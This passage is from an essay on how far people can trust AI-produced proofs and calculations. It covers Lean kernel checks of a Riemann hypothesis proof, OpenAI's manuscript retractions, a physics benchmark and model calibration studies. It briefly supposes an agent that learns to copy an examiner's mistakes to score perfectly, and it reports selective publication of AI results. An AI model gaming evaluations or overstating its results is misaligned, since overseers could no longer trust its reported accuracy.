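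According to Xataka, a tool called Comparator confirmed that the file proves exactly this statement. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also used the proof to derive other claims equivalent to the hypothesis. This would probably have failed if the statement had been too weak. The derivations are deductive support, but they only help people who understand the other claims. This link ultimately depends on our ability to read mathematics, which we have to take on trust.

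**The rules are sound.** Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that the logic of an earlier version of Lean is consistent. His proof assumes standard set theory and the existence of certain infinite sets so large that set theory can't prove they exist. By Gödel's second theorem, any consistency proof for Lean's logic must assume something that this logic can't prove. This link therefore rests on deduction from Carneiro's assumptions, which are themselves taken as axioms.

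To trust a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, we need only the weaker assumption that Lean's logic is consistent. A consistent system never proves a false claim that all numbers pass some computer check, and Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is equivalent to such a claim. The claim is that the divisors of every whole number n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H, where H is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3.

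**The kernel follows the rules.** Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. For the Riemann proof, the two communities used Lean's own kernel and several others. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them. Nanoda, one of the independent checkers, accepted the proof after about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it after about three.

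Trust in con-leche and con-ron rests on deduction. Trust in the others rests on induction from their track record and from the agreement between separately written programs. That agreement would be weaker evidence if the programmers had all worked from the same mistaken description of the rules.

**The hardware ran the kernel.** A correctness proof for a checker doesn't cover the software and hardware beneath it. *who watches the watchers*, on the blog kirancodes, describes how Claude spent a night testing a formally verified compression program on more than 100 million inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs need to run. Only experience can justify trust in these underlying layers, which is the part of Fetzer's objection that survived. The Riemann case provides plenty of such experience. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de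 Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. To escape this check, a random fault would have had to recur in exactly the same form.

Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at approximately zero, and the audit supports him. Other recent proofs have had problems with the statement. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but if it doesn't follow the paper's argument, the fact that it passes the kernel's check is no evidence for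 that argument.

In October OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework for particle physics. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept without further properties. He is disputing the announcement, not the kernel's check of the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all, presumably because the certificate discourages people from checking the statement.

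### A model's word

Without a checker, readers of a machine's proof are in the same position as with Simon. No one has proved that a language model's conclusions are true, so readers who can't follow its argument need either a track record or an entitlement to believe its conclusion. De Moura says that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics.

The largest test so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to a count in OpenAI's repository cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended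 on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

The three faulty manuscripts found by the second day are about 0.4% of the 722, but the true error rate could be much higher. The number found depends on how many there are and how hard people have looked. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching each faulty manuscript, three catches suggest about 30 faulty ones, and if the chance is 1%, they suggest about 300. OpenAI found these errors in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and outsiders had hardly started checking. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and warned that acceptance would take time.

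An error rate calculated over all 722 manuscripts would also be misleading, because they combine results that have Lean proofs with a larger number that don't, and the two groups can't be equally reliable. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones. The sign error showed that the manuscripts aren't independent either. OpenAI also gave the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how often the model's claimed solutions are correct.

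Experts could estimate an error rate by picking 50 problems at random from those without Lean code and checking one manuscript on each from beginning to end. If all 50 were correct, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 98% chance of being correct. The work would be slow, and some manuscripts may be too hard for the experts to follow.

People already treat the existence of Lean code as evidence in itself. The computer scientist Henry Yuen left a problem open in 2016 that OpenAI's model later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean formalisation, and adds that he will need time to digest it. His presumption is reasonable, but it rests on a report that a checker accepted something, and he would still have to find out which statement was formalised.

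### When the reasoner is better than its examiner

Most of physics has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge a machine by comparing its answers with their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Each answer is a number or list of numbers that is hard to guess. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, got 49 right in a single run.

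The agent's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the agent's answer was right in every case. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no agent solved, and its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

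A track record requires an examiner who knows the right answers. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time, the examiner's answer key is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They agree on 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%, of the problems, so the agent appears to be 88% accurate. A perfect agent would score only 90%, and a test of 50 problems is too small to tell the two apart. An agent that had learned to copy the examiner's mistakes would score 100%.

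Individual marks are also misleading. The agent and the key disagree on 11.8% of the problems. The agent is right and the key is wrong on 9.8% of all problems, so when the examiner marks an answer wrong, the agent is right about five times in six. Still, changing the key whenever the agent disagreed with it would repeat Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, because the agent could then never fail.

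Chandra and colleagues avoided this, because the experts changed their solutions only after finding the errors in them. People can often recognise a mistake they failed to avoid, so an examiner can be useful even when the agent is better at the calculation. But checking only the answers where the agent and the key disagree can raise the agent's score and never lower it, so some of the matching answers need checking too. Unrelated mistakes are very unlikely to produce the same long number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and the agent and the experts may both have relied on the same faulty formula in the literature.

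A proof checker's kernel couldn't have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could check one, because it only has to check that each step is valid. Where there is no such checker, examiners can still look for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as factoring 8,633. But they will only learn how good the agent is at problems of that kind, which may not be the ones they care about.

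### Asking a model how sure it is

If outsiders can't grade a model's answers, it would help if the model could state accurately how likely each one is to be right. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a version of Gemini 2.0. All four are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Each answered questions from five standard tests and gave its confidence as a percentage. All four tended to be overconfident, and the models often gave more than 85% for wrong answers.

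The models looked well calibrated on the two easiest tests, but largely because they scored highly on them. A model that claims 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 55 points on one where it gets 40% right. Mei and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in three of the models, whose calibration worsened nearly in step with falling accuracy. Only Claude's confidence depended noticeably less on the difficulty of the test. Good calibration on easy questions is therefore little evidence of good calibration on hard ones, where people most need it.

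Longer reasoning improved the models' calibration when it led to more right answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, longer reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues also tried something close to Hume's second judgement. They showed the model's reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked it to look for flaws and give a new confidence. In one case, a model gave 1961 as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, with 75% confidence. The fresh session flagged that the date rested on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. The correct year was 1969. This kind of review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident,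 so its value has to be measured for each model.

All four models date from between December 2024 and February 2025 and are much weaker than the ones now producing new mathematics, so their overconfidence is a poor guide to how today's models would do. Mathematicians could run a better test with Lean by asking a current model how confident it is that each of several hundred unproved lemmas is true, then having it try to prove or refute each one formally. Lean's kernel would check the proofs, so no examiner would need to be as good as the model. Lemmas the model could neither prove nor refute would stay ungraded, and those are likely to be the hardest.
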